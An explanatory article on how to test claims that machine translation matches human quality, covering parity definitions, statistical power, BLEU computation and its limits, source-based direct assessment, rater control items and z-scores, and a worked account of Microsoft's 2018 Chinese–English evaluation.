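# Testing human-parity claims in machine translation with human assessments and BLEU

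## What a claim of human parity says

To claim human parity is to say that a machine translation system has matched the quality of human translators, at least for some pair of languages and some kind of text. Companies and research groups have made such claims since the mid-2010s. Other researchers have repeated some of the tests, partly on the same translations, and got different results. Much of the disagreement arises because people use "parity" for findings of very different strength.

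A test of such a claim starts from a source text, normally one in its author's own language, such as a Chinese news article. The system and a human translator each translate it. Evaluators call the human version the reference translation because ordinary evaluations measure systems against it. In a parity test, it is also the translation the system has to match. Raters then work through the translations segment by segment. In older tests a segment was a single sentence. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that by 2025 a segment was one or more paragraphs, about 100 words in total, and a document was usually a whole news article or a thread of social media posts. The English news texts in that evaluation came to 14 documents, 94 segments and 8,917 words.

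Translation quality includes adequacy, the degree to which a translation keeps the meaning of the source text, and fluency, how natural it sounds in the new language. A reader can judge fluency without knowing the source. For example, the German sentence *Der Vertrag läuft Ende Mai aus* means "The contract expires at the end of May". The translation "The contract begins at the end of May" is fluent but wrong, while "The contract runs itself out by end of May" is clumsy but keeps the meaning. Many rating scales combine adequacy and fluency. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale from 0 to 100 on which a translation needs both complete transfer of meaning and perfectly natural wording to reach the top band of 85 to 100.

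Much of the evidence on parity comes from WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, which began as a workshop in 2006 and became a conference ten years later. In its main shared task, the organisers collect fresh source texts, participants submit their systems' translations, and human raters judge the results. The task, now called General Machine Translation, used to cover only news. In 2025 the organisers evaluated 60 systems. Participants submitted 36 of these, and the organisers collected the output of the other 24, which were large language models and online services. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) describes how the organisers also buy human translations from professional agencies and rank them alongside the systems. They rank the entries in clusters, which are groups of neighbouring entries that the significance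 test does not separate. Readers can therefore see whether a system shares a cluster with the human translation or ranks above it. The organisers also publish the texts, translations and ratings, so anyone can check the comparison.

The earliest prominent claim was also the most cautious. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, wrote that their system "approaches the accuracy achieved by average bilingual human translators" on some test sets. Le and Schuster (2016) added in the public announcement, *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale*, that machine translation was "by no means solved". At Microsoft, Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) claimed parity outright in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*. The same year, the best English–Czech system at WMT scored significantly higher than the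 human reference, though the organisers warned against taking this as evidence of parity. Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020) discuss both cases in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*. Further claims came out of the WMT news task in 2019, and in 2020 Martin Popel and colleagues claimed news translation quality "comparable to human professionals" for an English–Czech system. Since then, the main place to look for such claims has been the WMT rankings, especially those of 2024, 2025 and 2026.

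### Two definitions

Hassan and colleagues thought that earlier announcements had been too optimistic and that nobody could discuss parity usefully without defining it, so they wrote two definitions.

Under the intuitive definition, a machine has achieved parity if a bilingual human judges its translation equivalent in quality to a human's. This is close to what most people would mean by parity, but an evaluator cannot apply it as it stands because it does not specify how many judges and sentences the comparison needs, or how close two translations must be to count as equivalent.

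To make parity measurable, the Microsoft team assumed that people can measure quality by scoring translations of single sentences, and that one can generalise from single sentences to a test set. From these assumptions they derived and adopted a statistical definition, under which a machine has achieved parity if there is "no statistically significant difference" between the human quality scores for its translations of a test set and the scores for the corresponding human translations. They acknowledged that parity in this sense does not mean that the machine is better than the human or that its output is free of errors. Their analysis found wrong words in 7.64 per cent of the sentences. They also acknowledged that a finding of parity applies to one test set and one set of human translations, and does not automatically extend to other subjects or languages.

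The statistical definition shifts the burden of proof, because it requires only that nobody finds a difference, while the intuitive definition requires somebody to find the two translations equivalent. A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, here that the two translations are equally good, and rejects it only if the ratings would be improbable if it were true, by convention with a probability below 5 per cent. Läubli and colleagues state this for their own experiments, where the null hypothesis is that raters prefer neither translation. Parity is therefore assumed from the start, and a test too weak to detect a difference will not reject it.

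The number of segments in a study can determine whether it finds parity. Suppose that the human translation is better by an average of 2 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and that the difference between the two ratings of a segment has a standard deviation of 25 points. With 100 segments, the standard error of the average difference is 25/√100 = 2.5 points, so an observed gap is significant only if it is about 4.9 points or more. The test will detect the real difference about one time in eight, and the study will usually end in a declaration of parity. With 2,500 segments, the standard error falls to 0.5 points and the threshold to about 1 point. The test will then detect the difference about 98 times in 100, so a declaration of parity will be rare.

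Too few ratings are only one reason a test may find no significant difference between human and machine translation. Careless raters add noise, which widens the standard error. Raters who miss subtle mistakes shrink the measured difference. Easy sentences push both translations towards the top of the scale, where there is little room for a difference, and a poor human translation is easier for the machine to match. In most research, faults like these make the hoped-for result harder to show, but they make parity easier to claim, so the design of a parity test deserves more suspicion than its result.

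Both definitions also leave "quality" undefined. Microsoft's raters judged only how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning of the source text, so the finding concerned adequacy. Läubli and colleagues later compared translations by the same system and the same human translators, testing adequacy and fluency separately with pairs of isolated sentences. On adequacy, professional translators chose the machine in 49.5 per cent of 208 judgments and the human in 41.4 per cent, and the rest were ties; the difference was not significant. On fluency, native English revisers preferred the human in 106 of the 172 cases in which they had a preference, and that difference was significant. A report of "parity" based on these results is therefore incomplete unless it names the dimension.

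### Four claims under one name

The weakest claim of parity is that the system and human translations received the same average score on one test set, which describes only the ratings collected. In Google's 2016 evaluation, raters fluent in both languages scored 500 sentences per language pair on a scale from 0 to 6. From French to English, the system averaged 5.343 and the human translations 5.404. From English to Chinese, the averages were 4.594 and 4.987. Google did not call this parity. Even an exact tie would not have shown how the system would score on another 500 sentences, or how its errors were distributed. A system that is slightly better than a careful translator on most sentences and badly wrong on a few can have the same average.

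Microsoft's statistical definition of human parity is a finding of no detectable difference between the scores of human and machine translations. The average scores can still differ, because a visible gap may not be statistically significant in a small study. The finding depends on the sensitivity of the test as much as on the quality of the translations, and a reader needs the number of ratings and their spread to separate the two.

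A claim that a system's output is preferred to one particular human reference can be weaker than a claim of parity, depending on the reference. In the Microsoft evaluation, the best system tied with one human translation and significantly beat two others, so the same output would have looked superhuman if it had been compared only with those two. The human references at WMT vary too. In 2024, different sponsors paid for different language pairs and used different agencies, which Kocmi and colleagues note could affect quality. On the WMT (2026) task page, the organisers encouraged translators to post-edit, that is, to correct machine output instead of translating from scratch, and planned no human reference for many language pairs. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) ran an automatic judge over the 2026 material, which contained both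 kinds of human translation. The post-edited translations had an average rank of 1.3 and those from scratch 13.3, so a system in fifth place would rank below the first kind and above the second. Human raters did not produce these ranks, and Kim, Park and Kim point out that the judge may simply favour wording that stays close to the source.

A newspaper reader will understand parity to mean that a system equals professional translators in general. This is a claim about many translators, working under ordinary conditions on the range of texts that clients bring them, so an evaluator would have to sample translators as well as sentences to support it. Hassan and colleagues expressly did not claim that their result extends to other domains or language pairs. But their abstract describes the system's quality as "at human parity when compared to professional human translations", and others can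 easily repeat that phrase without mentioning the test set.

An invented case shows how much the four can differ. A travel company tests a system on 100 sentences from hotel descriptions, comparing it with one human translation that a freelancer finished overnight. Bilingual raters score both versions from 0 to 100. The system scores 3 points higher on 70 sentences because its wording is smoother, and 7 points lower on the other 30 because it gets a detail wrong. The gains (70 × 3 = 210) and losses (30 × 7 = 210) cancel out, so both versions average 80 and a paired test on the scores finds no difference. When the raters see the versions side by side, they choose the system's 70 times out of 100, which is a statistically significant majority if one counts preferences and ignores their size. The company can now truthfully claim an equal average, no detectable difference and a preference over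 its reference. It then orders translations of the same sentences from five professionals with normal deadlines, and the same raters give these an average of 88. The system is therefore 8 points below ordinary professional work on an easy kind of text, and it has not been tested on harder texts such as contracts.

### What a test has to settle

The outcome of the hotel case depended on choices the company made before it received any ratings. Every parity test involves such choices, and an evaluator can make them in the order below.

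Hassan and colleagues considered scores like BLEU "nearly useless" for judging human or near-human translations, which is a reason to use human raters when testing for parity. BLEU is an automatic score from 0 to 100 that measures how many word sequences a translation shares with one or more reference translations. It costs almost nothing, but a sentence often has several good translations that share few words.

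An evaluator who uses human raters must choose whether they score one translation at a time, compare several translations of the same source text, or mark individual errors. These protocols yield different data. For example, Läubli and colleagues observe that a ranking shows which translation is better but not by how much.

The subject and difficulty of the texts also matter, as does their origin, because a "source text" may itself be a translation from another language. The evaluator has to decide whether raters see single sentences or whole documents. It also matters who made the reference translation, under what conditions and with what help from machines, and whether the raters are crowd workers, bilingual researchers or professional translators. Läubli and colleagues changed the raters, the context and the reference translations when they re-examined the Microsoft claim. Each change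 they considered an improvement made the human translation look better.

The last choice is the statistic. A test for a difference can support the statement that one side is better. To support the statement that the two are equal, the evaluator must set in advance the largest difference that would count as negligible, then show that the actual difference is smaller. With these choices in mind, a reader can work out which of the four statements the evidence for a published claim supports, from the WMT results of 2018 to those of 2026.

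## How BLEU is computed and how human translations score on it

Kishore Papineni and three colleagues at IBM introduced BLEU (Bilingual Evaluation Understudy) in 2002, in *BLEU: a Method for Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation*, as a stand-in for human raters. Developers who change a system every day can run the program on each version when they cannot hire raters that often. BLEU does not use the source text.

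### The formula

To compute BLEU, a program first splits the output and the reference into tokens, which are words and usually punctuation marks. An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive tokens, so "Monday evening" is a 2-gram. For each n from 1 to 4, the program then calculates the precision, pₙ, which is the share of n-grams in the output that also occur in the reference.

The program also clips matches, so an n-gram in the output can match only as many times as it occurs in the reference. Without clipping, an output that only repeats "the" would have perfect 1-gram precision against any reference containing that word. With several references, the limit is the highest count in any one of them.

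BLEU is the geometric mean of the four precisions, multiplied by a brevity penalty (BP):

BLEU = 100 × BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

Here c is the number of tokens in the output and r is the number in the reference. With several references, r is the length of the one closest in length to the output. The penalty is needed because precision doesn't account for missing text, so without it a system could score well by translating only the easy parts.

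### A worked example

Suppose the reference is "The committee rejected the proposal on Monday evening", which has 8 tokens. The table gives the matches for three possible outputs.

| Output | 1-grams | 2-grams | 3-grams | 4-grams | BP | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The committee accepted the proposal on Monday evening | 7/8 | 5/7 | 3/6 | 2/5 | 1 | 59.5 |
| The committee rejected the proposal | 5/5 | 4/4 | 3/3 | 2/2 | 0.549 | 54.9 |
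| On Monday night the panel turned the plan down | 2/9 | 0/8 | 0/7 | 0/6 | 1 | 0 |

In the first output, "accepted" is the only word that differs from the reference. Because of it, one of the eight 1-grams does not match, along with two of the seven 2-grams, three of the six 3-grams and three of the five 4-grams. The product of the precisions is 7/8 × 5/7 × 3/6 × 2/5 = 0.125, and its fourth root is 0.595. The output and the reference are the same length, so there is no brevity penalty and the score is 59.5. The word "accepted" reverses the committee's decision. With "dismissed" in its place, the output would be a good translation but would still score 59.5.

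The second output is correct but leaves out the date. All its n-grams match, so only the brevity penalty, e^(1 − 8/5) = 0.549, lowers its score.

The third output is correct and complete, but it scores 0. Only "Monday" and one "the" match. The second "the" doesn't match because the reference contains the lower-case form only once, and "On" doesn't match "on" because BLEU is usually case-sensitive. No 2-gram matches, so the 2-gram precision is zero, and the score is zero because BLEU multiplies the precisions together.

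### Whole test sets and single segments

Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU for whole test sets, where zeros are rare. The program adds up the matches and the n-grams over all segments before it divides. If the first and third outputs above formed a test set of two segments, the precisions would be 9/17, 5/15, 3/13 and 2/11, and the score would be 29.3. None of these precisions is zero, but all the matches longer than one word come from the incorrect translation. In a larger test set, accidents of wording partly cancel out between two systems that translate in a similar way, but not if one translator consistently words things differently from the reference.

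Evaluators who want a score for each segment use smoothing, which replaces the zeros with small positive values. SacreBLEU, a free program for computing BLEU, by default counts the first zero as half a match, the next as a quarter and the next as an eighth. The third output then has precisions of 2/9, 1/16, 1/28 and 1/48 and scores 5.7, still a tenth of the score for the reversed sentence. Chen and Cherry (2014), in *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU*, tested seven methods on translations into English. The best method ranked about 62 per cent of translation pairs in the same order as human raters, compared with 58 per cent without smoothing. BLEU is therefore weak evidence about a single segment, whichever method is used.

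### Settings that change the score

Tokenisation can change BLEU even when the translations stay the same. Suppose the reference and the first output in the table both end with a full stop. If the tokeniser leaves the full stop attached to "evening", the score is still 59.5. If the tokeniser splits it off, the full stop counts as one more matching token, and the score rises to 66.1.

The effect persists over whole test sets. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, scored one online system on the WMT 2017 test sets under several common settings. For German to English, the same output scored 31.2 with one widely used tokeniser and 33.0 with the official WMT script. Over twelve translation directions, the settings changed the score by about 1 point on average, more than the improvement many papers report. The choice of tokeniser matters far more in Japanese, which does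 not put spaces between words. In an example from the SacreBLEU documentation, one output scores 2.1 with the default tokeniser and 14.5 with a Japanese one.

The score also depends on the number of references. The online system scored 22.04 against one English–Finnish reference and 25.25 against two. The name of a test set can also be ambiguous. Post points out that the WMT 2014 English–German set has two versions, one with 2,737 sentences and one with 3,004, and that many papers do not specify which they used.

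Post wrote SacreBLEU to deal with this. It takes plain text, applies its own tokenisation to both output and reference, and prints a signature to publish with the score, such as `nrefs:1|case:mixed|eff:no|tok:13a|smooth:exp|version:2.0.0`. This signature records one reference, case-sensitive matching, the full range of n-gram lengths, the WMT tokeniser, the default smoothing and the version of the program. Two BLEU scores are comparable only if the signatures, the test set and the references are the same.

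### Human translations score far below 100

Human translations can score far below BLEU's maximum of 100. Papineni and colleagues scored translations of about 500 sentences from Chinese news stories against two references. A native English speaker's translation scored 25.7, one by a translator without native command of either language scored 19.3, and the best of three machine translation systems scored 9.3. Using four references instead of two raised the score of the native speaker's translation to 34.7.

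The reason is that a sentence can be translated correctly in so many ways. Dreyer and Marcu (2012), in *HyTER*, asked annotators to write as many correct English versions as they could of 102 Arabic and 102 Chinese sentences, averaging 24 words. The annotators worked phrase by phrase, and a program combined their alternatives into more than 20 billion versions of a typical sentence. Even these collections did not contain every translation that an independent professional had written. On average, the nearest version differed from the professional's by 19 per cent of the words for Arabic and 34 per cent for Chinese. Even with four references, BLEU compares a translation with only four of the billions of correct versions.

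BLEU also magnifies small differences in wording, because changing one word can stop as many as four 4-grams from matching. Two good translations may therefore share most of their words but few four-word sequences.

The next table compares human and machine translations scored against the same references. The figures from Dreyer and Marcu are averages over four human translations and five systems. The figures from Toral (2020), *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, are for the best German–English system at WMT 2019 and two human translations, which Toral calls REF and HUMAN.

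| Test | References | Human BLEU | Machine BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papineni and colleagues, Chinese–English | 2 | 25.7 (native speaker) | 9.3 (best system) |
| Dreyer and Marcu, Arabic–English | 1 | 40.1 | 30.9 |
| Dreyer and Marcu, Arabic–English | 3 | 58.5 | 42.6 |
| Dreyer and Marcu, Chinese–English | 1 | 28.1 | 15.7 |
| Dreyer and Marcu, Chinese–English | 3 | 45.8 | 24.8 |
| Toral, German–English | REF | 21.9 (HUMAN) | 35.9 |
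| Toral, German–English | HUMAN | 21.9 (REF) | 26.5 |

Human scores in the table range from 21.9 to 58.5, depending on the language pair, the number of references and the translators, so no fixed BLEU score can mark human level. Nevertheless, Google Cloud's guide *The BLEU translation quality metric* includes a scale that labels scores above 60 "Quality often better than human". *Leveraging Sentence-oriented Augmentation and Transformer-Based Architecture for Vietnamese-Bahnaric Translation* (2026) reprints this scale as a rough guideline. The scale would label the native speaker's translation "The gist is clear, but has significant grammatical errors" based on its score of 25.7, and "Understandable to good translations" based on its score of 34.7.

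A system can score above 60 BLEU for reasons that have little to do with how well it translates. The texts may be repetitive, there may be many references, the reference may be post-edited output from a similar system, or the system may have seen the reference during training.

### Why a system can outscore a human translator

Since there is no fixed BLEU threshold for parity, an evaluator might score a human translation against the same references and declare parity when the system reaches that score. This would have given the right answer in the older tests, where human translations had higher BLEU than machine translations and were also much better. Raters in the study by Dreyer and Marcu gave the human translations about 95 points out of 100 and the machine translations about 50.

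Toral's figures show how the relative threshold fails when the systems are good. With REF as the reference, the system scores 14 points more than HUMAN, and with HUMAN as the reference, it scores 4.6 points more than REF. By this measure the system is superhuman with either reference, yet the two professional translators who compared the versions significantly preferred HUMAN to the system's output. Toral used BLEU to find out how similar the three translations were, not to judge their quality, because the WMT raters had scored the system and HUMAN by comparing them with REF and might have marked HUMAN down for its different wording.

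BLEU measures how closely a translation matches one person's choice of words, which gives a machine translation system several advantages. The system tends to produce common renderings in an order close to that of the source text, so it will share many n-grams with a translator who works literally, while a translator who recasts sentences to make them read better will share fewer. Developers can also tune a system to raise its BLEU score, whereas human translators don't try to raise theirs. If the reference is post-edited, as the WMT organisers encouraged in 2026, some of its wording comes from a machine.

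The reference can also be wrong. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examined the WMT evaluations of 2022 to 2024 in which experts had marked errors in both the human references and the systems' output. Depending on the language pair, between 19 and 87 per cent of the reference segments contained at least one marked error. The reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three in 2024. A system that translates correctly where the reference has a mistake loses n-gram matches. When systems were much worse than the reference, a system that moved closer to it had usually improved. That is no longer safe to assume once the best system ranks above the reference, which is the situation a parity test investigates.

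### What BLEU can still do

Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn set out most of these limits early, in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (2006). They argued that a higher BLEU score is neither sufficient nor necessary for a better translation.

It is not sufficient because BLEU places few constraints on word order. One can cut the output between any two neighbouring words that do not form a 2-gram found in a reference, and rearrange the pieces without losing a match. One output of 18 tokens with 10 matching 2-grams could be put in at least 8! = 40,320 orders without lowering its score, and nearly all of them would be nonsense.

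Callison-Burch and colleagues used a 2005 Arabic–English evaluation by NIST, the US standards agency, to show that a translation can be better without scoring higher on BLEU. Human raters ranked one of the seven entries first, but it came sixth on BLEU. English speakers had produced it by choosing among automatic translations of each phrase and editing the result. The other six entries came from statistical systems of the same type, trained on the same texts. Among those six, BLEU accounted for 87 per cent of the variation in the raters' adequacy scores. With the edited entry included, the figure fell to 14 per cent. In a second experiment, BLEU greatly underestimated the quality of Systran, which used hand-written rules, relative to two statistical systems. A parity test always contains such an outlier, because it compares a human translation with machine output.

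The same evidence supports a narrower use of BLEU. Callison-Burch and colleagues considered it appropriate for tracking broad changes to a single system, comparing systems that translate in similar ways, and tuning. For example, a developer who retrains a system on cleaner data can translate the same test set before and after, then score both versions with the same references and settings. Both versions will word most translations similarly, so a clear rise in BLEU is reasonable evidence of progress, and a sudden fall probably means something has broken. BLEU is much less useful for detecting improvements that affect few sentences, such as correct handling of negation, because they hardly change the total score.

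Even in this narrower use, small differences in BLEU need a significance test. SacreBLEU can repeatedly resample the segments of a test set and compare two systems on each sample. In its example from WMT 2017, scores of 26.6 and 26.7 were not significantly different (p = 0.31), while 26.6 and 20.8 were (p = 0.001). Readers may not notice even a statistically significant difference. Scores are also not comparable across language pairs. Google Cloud's *Evaluate translation models* warns that 50 for English to German is not comparable with 50 for Japanese to English, and adds that learned metrics, which are neural models trained on human ratings, correlate better with raters' judgments.

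When preparing a parity test, BLEU is most useful as a measure of similarity between translations, as in Toral's study. An evaluator can compute it for every pair of translations in minutes, before any rater starts work. If a human translation is unusually similar to one system's output, the evaluator should ask the agency whether the translator post-edited that output. Raters should not score one human translation by comparing it with another if the two are very different.

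## How to run source-based direct assessment

In direct assessment (DA), a rater scores one translation at a time on a scale from 0 to 100. In the source-based form, bilingual raters compare the translation with the source text, so they can score human and machine translations in the same way. Hassan and colleagues used this form for Microsoft's parity claim, and WMT chose a variant for all language pairs in 2023.

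A research group in Melbourne developed direct assessment because WMT raters, who then ranked translations from best to worst, often disagreed with each other and with their own earlier judgments. In *Continuous Measurement Scales in Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2013) asked crowd workers to rate fluency either in five categories or on a continuous scale. With the continuous scale, the researchers could test each worker's consistency statistically and drop the unreliable ones. When the remaining workers saw the same translation twice, their two scores differed by 9.5 points on average, compared with 14.0 points for all workers.

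In *Can Machine Translation Systems be Evaluated by the Crowd Alone?* (2017), Graham, Baldwin and colleagues turned this into a full procedure and repeated WMT's 2012 evaluation of Spanish–English systems. With the same number of judgments per system, DA found significant differences for 70 per cent of system pairs, while the original rankings had found them for only 20 per cent. The raters in both studies worked entirely in the target language. Source-based DA keeps most of the procedure but has raters compare each translation with the source text instead of a reference translation.

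### Sampling the segments and mixing the translations

The evaluator first draws a random sample of source segments from the test set. Every entrant, whether a system or a human translator, should be rated on the same segments, because otherwise one may look better only because its segments were easier. *Findings of the 2023 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT23)* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2023) describes how the organisers sampled documents, took at most the first ten segments of each, and balanced the number of segments across types of text such as news and product reviews. They aimed for about 1,500 ratings per entrant, but the actual averages ranged from 970 for German to English, where a segment was a whole paragraph, to 1,657 for Czech to Ukrainian.

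The evaluator then adds the human translations to the pool under anonymous labels and shuffles it, because raters should not know which translations are human. In the 2017 procedure, Graham and colleagues did not tell raters that they were judging machine translation. Each rater also received roughly equal numbers of translations from every system, so a harsh rater lowered all the systems' scores by a similar amount.

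Two systems often translate a short sentence identically. In 2018, WMT collected one score for the shared translation and counted it for both systems (Knowles and Lo, 2024, *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*). This saves work, but it is only possible when raters see sentences in isolation. In a document, the surrounding sentences will differ between the systems and may affect the score.

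### The screen and the question

Microsoft's raters saw a Chinese sentence and one English translation, and used a slider from 0 ("Not at all") to 100 ("Perfectly") to rate how accurately the English conveyed "the semantics of the source text". This wording covers only adequacy, so an evaluator who wants to claim parity in fluency needs a separate question.

In the 2017 design, the slider starts in the middle and has marks at the quarter points but no numbers. Raters must score each translation before they see the next, and they cannot go back. Graham and colleagues chose to show translations one at a time because a translation tends to get a lower score when a very good one appears beside it.

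The instructions should also cover doubtful cases. For example, it may be unclear from the source sentence whether a doctor is a man or a woman, even though the translation must specify one. One rater may accept the choice because it is possible, while another deducts points because it may be wrong. Knowles and Lo list such gaps in the instructions among the causes of disagreement, along with misreading, tiredness and sliders so sensitive that a slight movement of the mouse noticeably changes the score.

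### Control items and unreliable raters

Each task in the 2017 procedure has 100 translations. Seventy are ordinary system outputs, and the other 30 are control items: 10 exact repeats of outputs in the task, 10 deliberately damaged versions of other outputs, and 10 reference translations. At least 40 other translations separate each control item from its matching output, so raters are unlikely to remember their first score. In a source-based parity test, the human translation is one of the entries being scored, so the evaluator relies on the repeats and damaged versions as controls.

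To damage a translation for an adequacy test, Graham and colleagues had a program delete a run of words from it. The program deleted three words from a sentence of six to eight, four from one of nine to fifteen, and about a fifth of the words from one of more than twenty. "The committee rejected the proposal on Monday evening" might become "The committee rejected the evening". WMT's program instead replaces a run of words with one of the same length from another sentence, which might give "The committee after the match on Monday evening". The inserted words are fluent in themselves, so raters have to read the whole sentence to notice the damage.

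For each rater, the evaluator then compares the drops in score from the original translations to their damaged versions with the differences between first and repeated scores. A careful rater's drops should be clearly larger. If a significance test does not confirm this at the 5 per cent level, the evaluator discards all of that rater's scores. In the 2017 study, only 94 of the 319 crowd workers who judged Spanish–English adequacy passed, as did 21 of the 45 for English–Spanish. Graham and colleagues still paid most of those who failed, and refused payment only when the answers were plainly automatic or extremely careless.

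Passing this test shows that a rater pays attention, but not that they would notice a wrong tense or a mistranslated legal term, because the damaged sentences are much worse than anything a good system produces. Knowles and Lo found that raters tended to give slightly lower scores to undamaged sentences when they had seen damaged ones earlier in the document. In 2023 the WMT organisers calculated the rankings without any document copy that contained a damaged segment.

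### Converting raw scores to z-scores

Raters differ in how strict they are and in how much of the scale they use. A z-score expresses each score relative to the rater's own habits:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the raw score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the scores this rater gave. A z-score of 1 means the translation scored one standard deviation above that rater's mean.

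Suppose a strict and a lenient rater each score two translations by system A and two by system B.

| Rater | Raw scores for A | Raw scores for B | μ | σ | z-scores for A | z-scores for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60, 50 | 40, 30 | 45 | 11.2 | 1.34, 0.45 | −0.45, −1.34 |
| Lenient | 90, 86 | 82, 78 | 84 | 4.5 | 1.34, 0.45 | −0.45, −1.34 |

Both raters prefer A, but the strict rater puts A 20 points ahead and the lenient rater only 8. The lenient rater's lowest score is also higher than the strict rater's highest. After standardisation, the two sets of scores are identical.

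Standardisation matters most when the raters do not split each system's translations evenly. Suppose the strict rater now scores six translations by A (60 three times and 50 three times) and two by B (40 and 30), while the lenient rater scores two by A (90 and 86) and six by B (82 three times and 78 three times). The raw averages are 63.25 for A and 68.75 for B, so B appears better although both raters prefer A. The average z-scores are 0.75 for A and −0.75 for B, which matches the raters' preference.

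However, z-scores can also introduce errors, because every rater's z-scores average zero regardless of which translations they rated. If one rater scores only the two best systems and another only the two worst, standardisation removes the real difference in quality between the two pairs. Balanced tasks prevent this, but they are hard to construct when raters work through whole documents, because a task of 100 segments can include only a few documents from a few systems.

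Partly for this reason, Kocmi and colleagues dropped z-scores in 2023, ranked systems by raw scores, and tried to spread the systems evenly across raters. They also had all the raters for a language pair score the same 100 additional segments. An evaluator could use these shared segments to estimate how strict each rater is, although WMT did not yet do so for its rankings.

### Averages, tests and clusters

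After removing the control items, the evaluator averages repeated ratings of the same segment, then averages the segment scores to get one score per entrant. It is best to publish both the raw averages and the z-scores, and to state whether μ and σ were calculated from all of a rater's work or separately for each task, since WMT has used both methods.

WMT compares two entrants with the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which ranks both entrants' scores together and checks whether one entrant's scores rank higher than chance would explain. The evaluator repeats the test for every pair and draws a cluster boundary wherever every entrant above it significantly beats every entrant below it.

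WMT also publishes a range of ranks for each entrant. An entrant's range starts at one more than the number of entrants that significantly beat it, and ends at the total number of entrants minus the number it significantly beats. The 2023 English–German evaluation had 13 entrants, including a human translation. None significantly beat the human translation, and it significantly beat seven of them, so its range was 1 to 6.

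Two entrants in the same cluster are not necessarily tied. *Assessing Human-Parity in Machine Translation on the Segment Level* (Graham, Federmann and colleagues, 2020) points out that the best German–English system at WMT 2019 shared a cluster with the human translation but significantly beat it in the pairwise test. A reader checking a parity claim should therefore look for the pairwise result.

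### Why a parity test needs the source text

In reference-based DA, raters compare a translation with a reference translation in the same language. In the 2017 version, they rated how far they agreed that "The black text adequately expresses the meaning of the gray text", where the gray text was the reference. Anyone who reads the target language well can do this, so raters are easier to find and cheaper than bilingual raters.

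Source-based DA needs raters who know the source language well enough to notice a lost nuance and the target language well enough to judge the translation. Such raters can be hard to recruit. In 2023 the WMT organisers could not collect enough reliable ratings in time for English paired with Hebrew, Russian and Ukrainian, and published no human rankings for those pairs in their report.

Seeing a reference influences raters. Hassan and colleagues cite a 2017 evaluation of spoken language translation in which raters gave higher scores when they saw the source text than when they saw a reference. If the reference says that a committee "accepted" a proposal when the source says "rejected", raters will mark down every system that translated the verb correctly. They may also favour wording that resembles the reference.

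Using the human translation as the reference also creates a problem in a parity test, because raters who score it are comparing a text with itself, and any careful rater will give it full marks. Graham and colleagues used such identical pairs as a control and caught many careless workers who had given them low scores. If an evaluator buys a second human translation and scores it against the first, raters are judging how well the two translators agree. When raters compare translations with the source text instead, neither human nor machine has this advantage or handicap, and the human translation can be ranked like any system's output.

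### DA+SQM, the variant with labelled points

WMT introduced a variant called DA+SQM (SQM stands for Scalar Quality Metric) in 2022 and used it for all language pairs in 2023. Raters still give a score from 0 to 100 on a slider, but the slider has seven marks labelled with levels of quality. Raters also see each segment in the context of its document. They score each segment and then the whole document, but only the segment scores count towards the ranking.

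With this change, WMT stopped using anonymous crowd workers to judge translations into English against a reference. Kocmi and colleagues report that 155 professional and semi-professional raters gave more than 175,000 judgments. Depending on the language pair, the raters were professional translators and linguists from Microsoft's pool; translators, researchers and students recruited by Charles University in Prague; or paid bilingual workers whom Toloka AI had tested on other tasks. Raters who failed the control items could not continue, and others redid their work where possible.

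The labels give raters some common reference points, but they do not make different raters' scores interchangeable. Knowles and Lo examined the 2022 calibration sets, in which several raters scored the same translations, and found that the raters still used the scale very differently.

### The Microsoft evaluation as a worked case

Hassan and colleagues compared nine translations of Chinese news sentences from the WMT 2017 test set. Three were human translations. A translation company produced two of these. It translated Reference-HT from scratch, with instructions not to use online translation, and made Reference-PE by correcting output from Google Translate. The third, Reference-WMT, was the original WMT reference, which the team knew contained errors. The six machine translations came from three versions of Microsoft's research system (Combo-4, Combo-5 and Combo-6), the best system at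 WMT 2017 (Sogou), and the online services of Microsoft (Online-A) and Google (Online-B).

The team ran six rating campaigns. In each, 15 bilingual crowd workers worked for about two hours and produced about 4,200 scores, and every translation received scores from three people. When several systems produced the same translation, its scores counted for all of them, so each system had at least 607 scores, or three for each of roughly 200 source sentences. Three campaigns used the same sample of sentences and nearly the same raters, to check whether the ratings were stable. The other three used new samples.

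The developers of the research system had no access to the human translations, and the co-author responsible for the rating software did not work on the system. The main result combines the three campaigns on the first sample. The table lists BLEU scores only for the systems.

| Entrant | Cluster | Average score | Average z | BLEU against Reference-WMT | BLEU against Reference-PE | BLEU against Reference-HT |
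|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combo-6 | 1 | 69.0 | 0.237 | 28.07 | 29.90 | 20.70 |
| Reference-HT | 1 | 68.5 | 0.220 | | | |
| Combo-5 | 1 | 68.9 | 0.216 | 28.18 | 29.61 | 20.48 |
| Combo-4 | 1 | 68.6 | 0.211 | 28.30 | 29.79 | 20.47 |
| Reference-PE | 2 | 67.3 | 0.141 | | | |
| Sogou | 3 | 62.3 | −0.094 | 26.37 | 30.69 | 19.71 |
| Reference-WMT | 3 | 62.1 | −0.115 | | | |
| Online-A | 4 | 56.0 | −0.398 | 24.38 | 28.82 | 17.12 |
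| Online-B | 4 | 54.1 | −0.468 | 33.56 | 46.97 | 17.70 |

The team based its claim of parity on the top cluster, which all three versions of the research system shared with Reference-HT.

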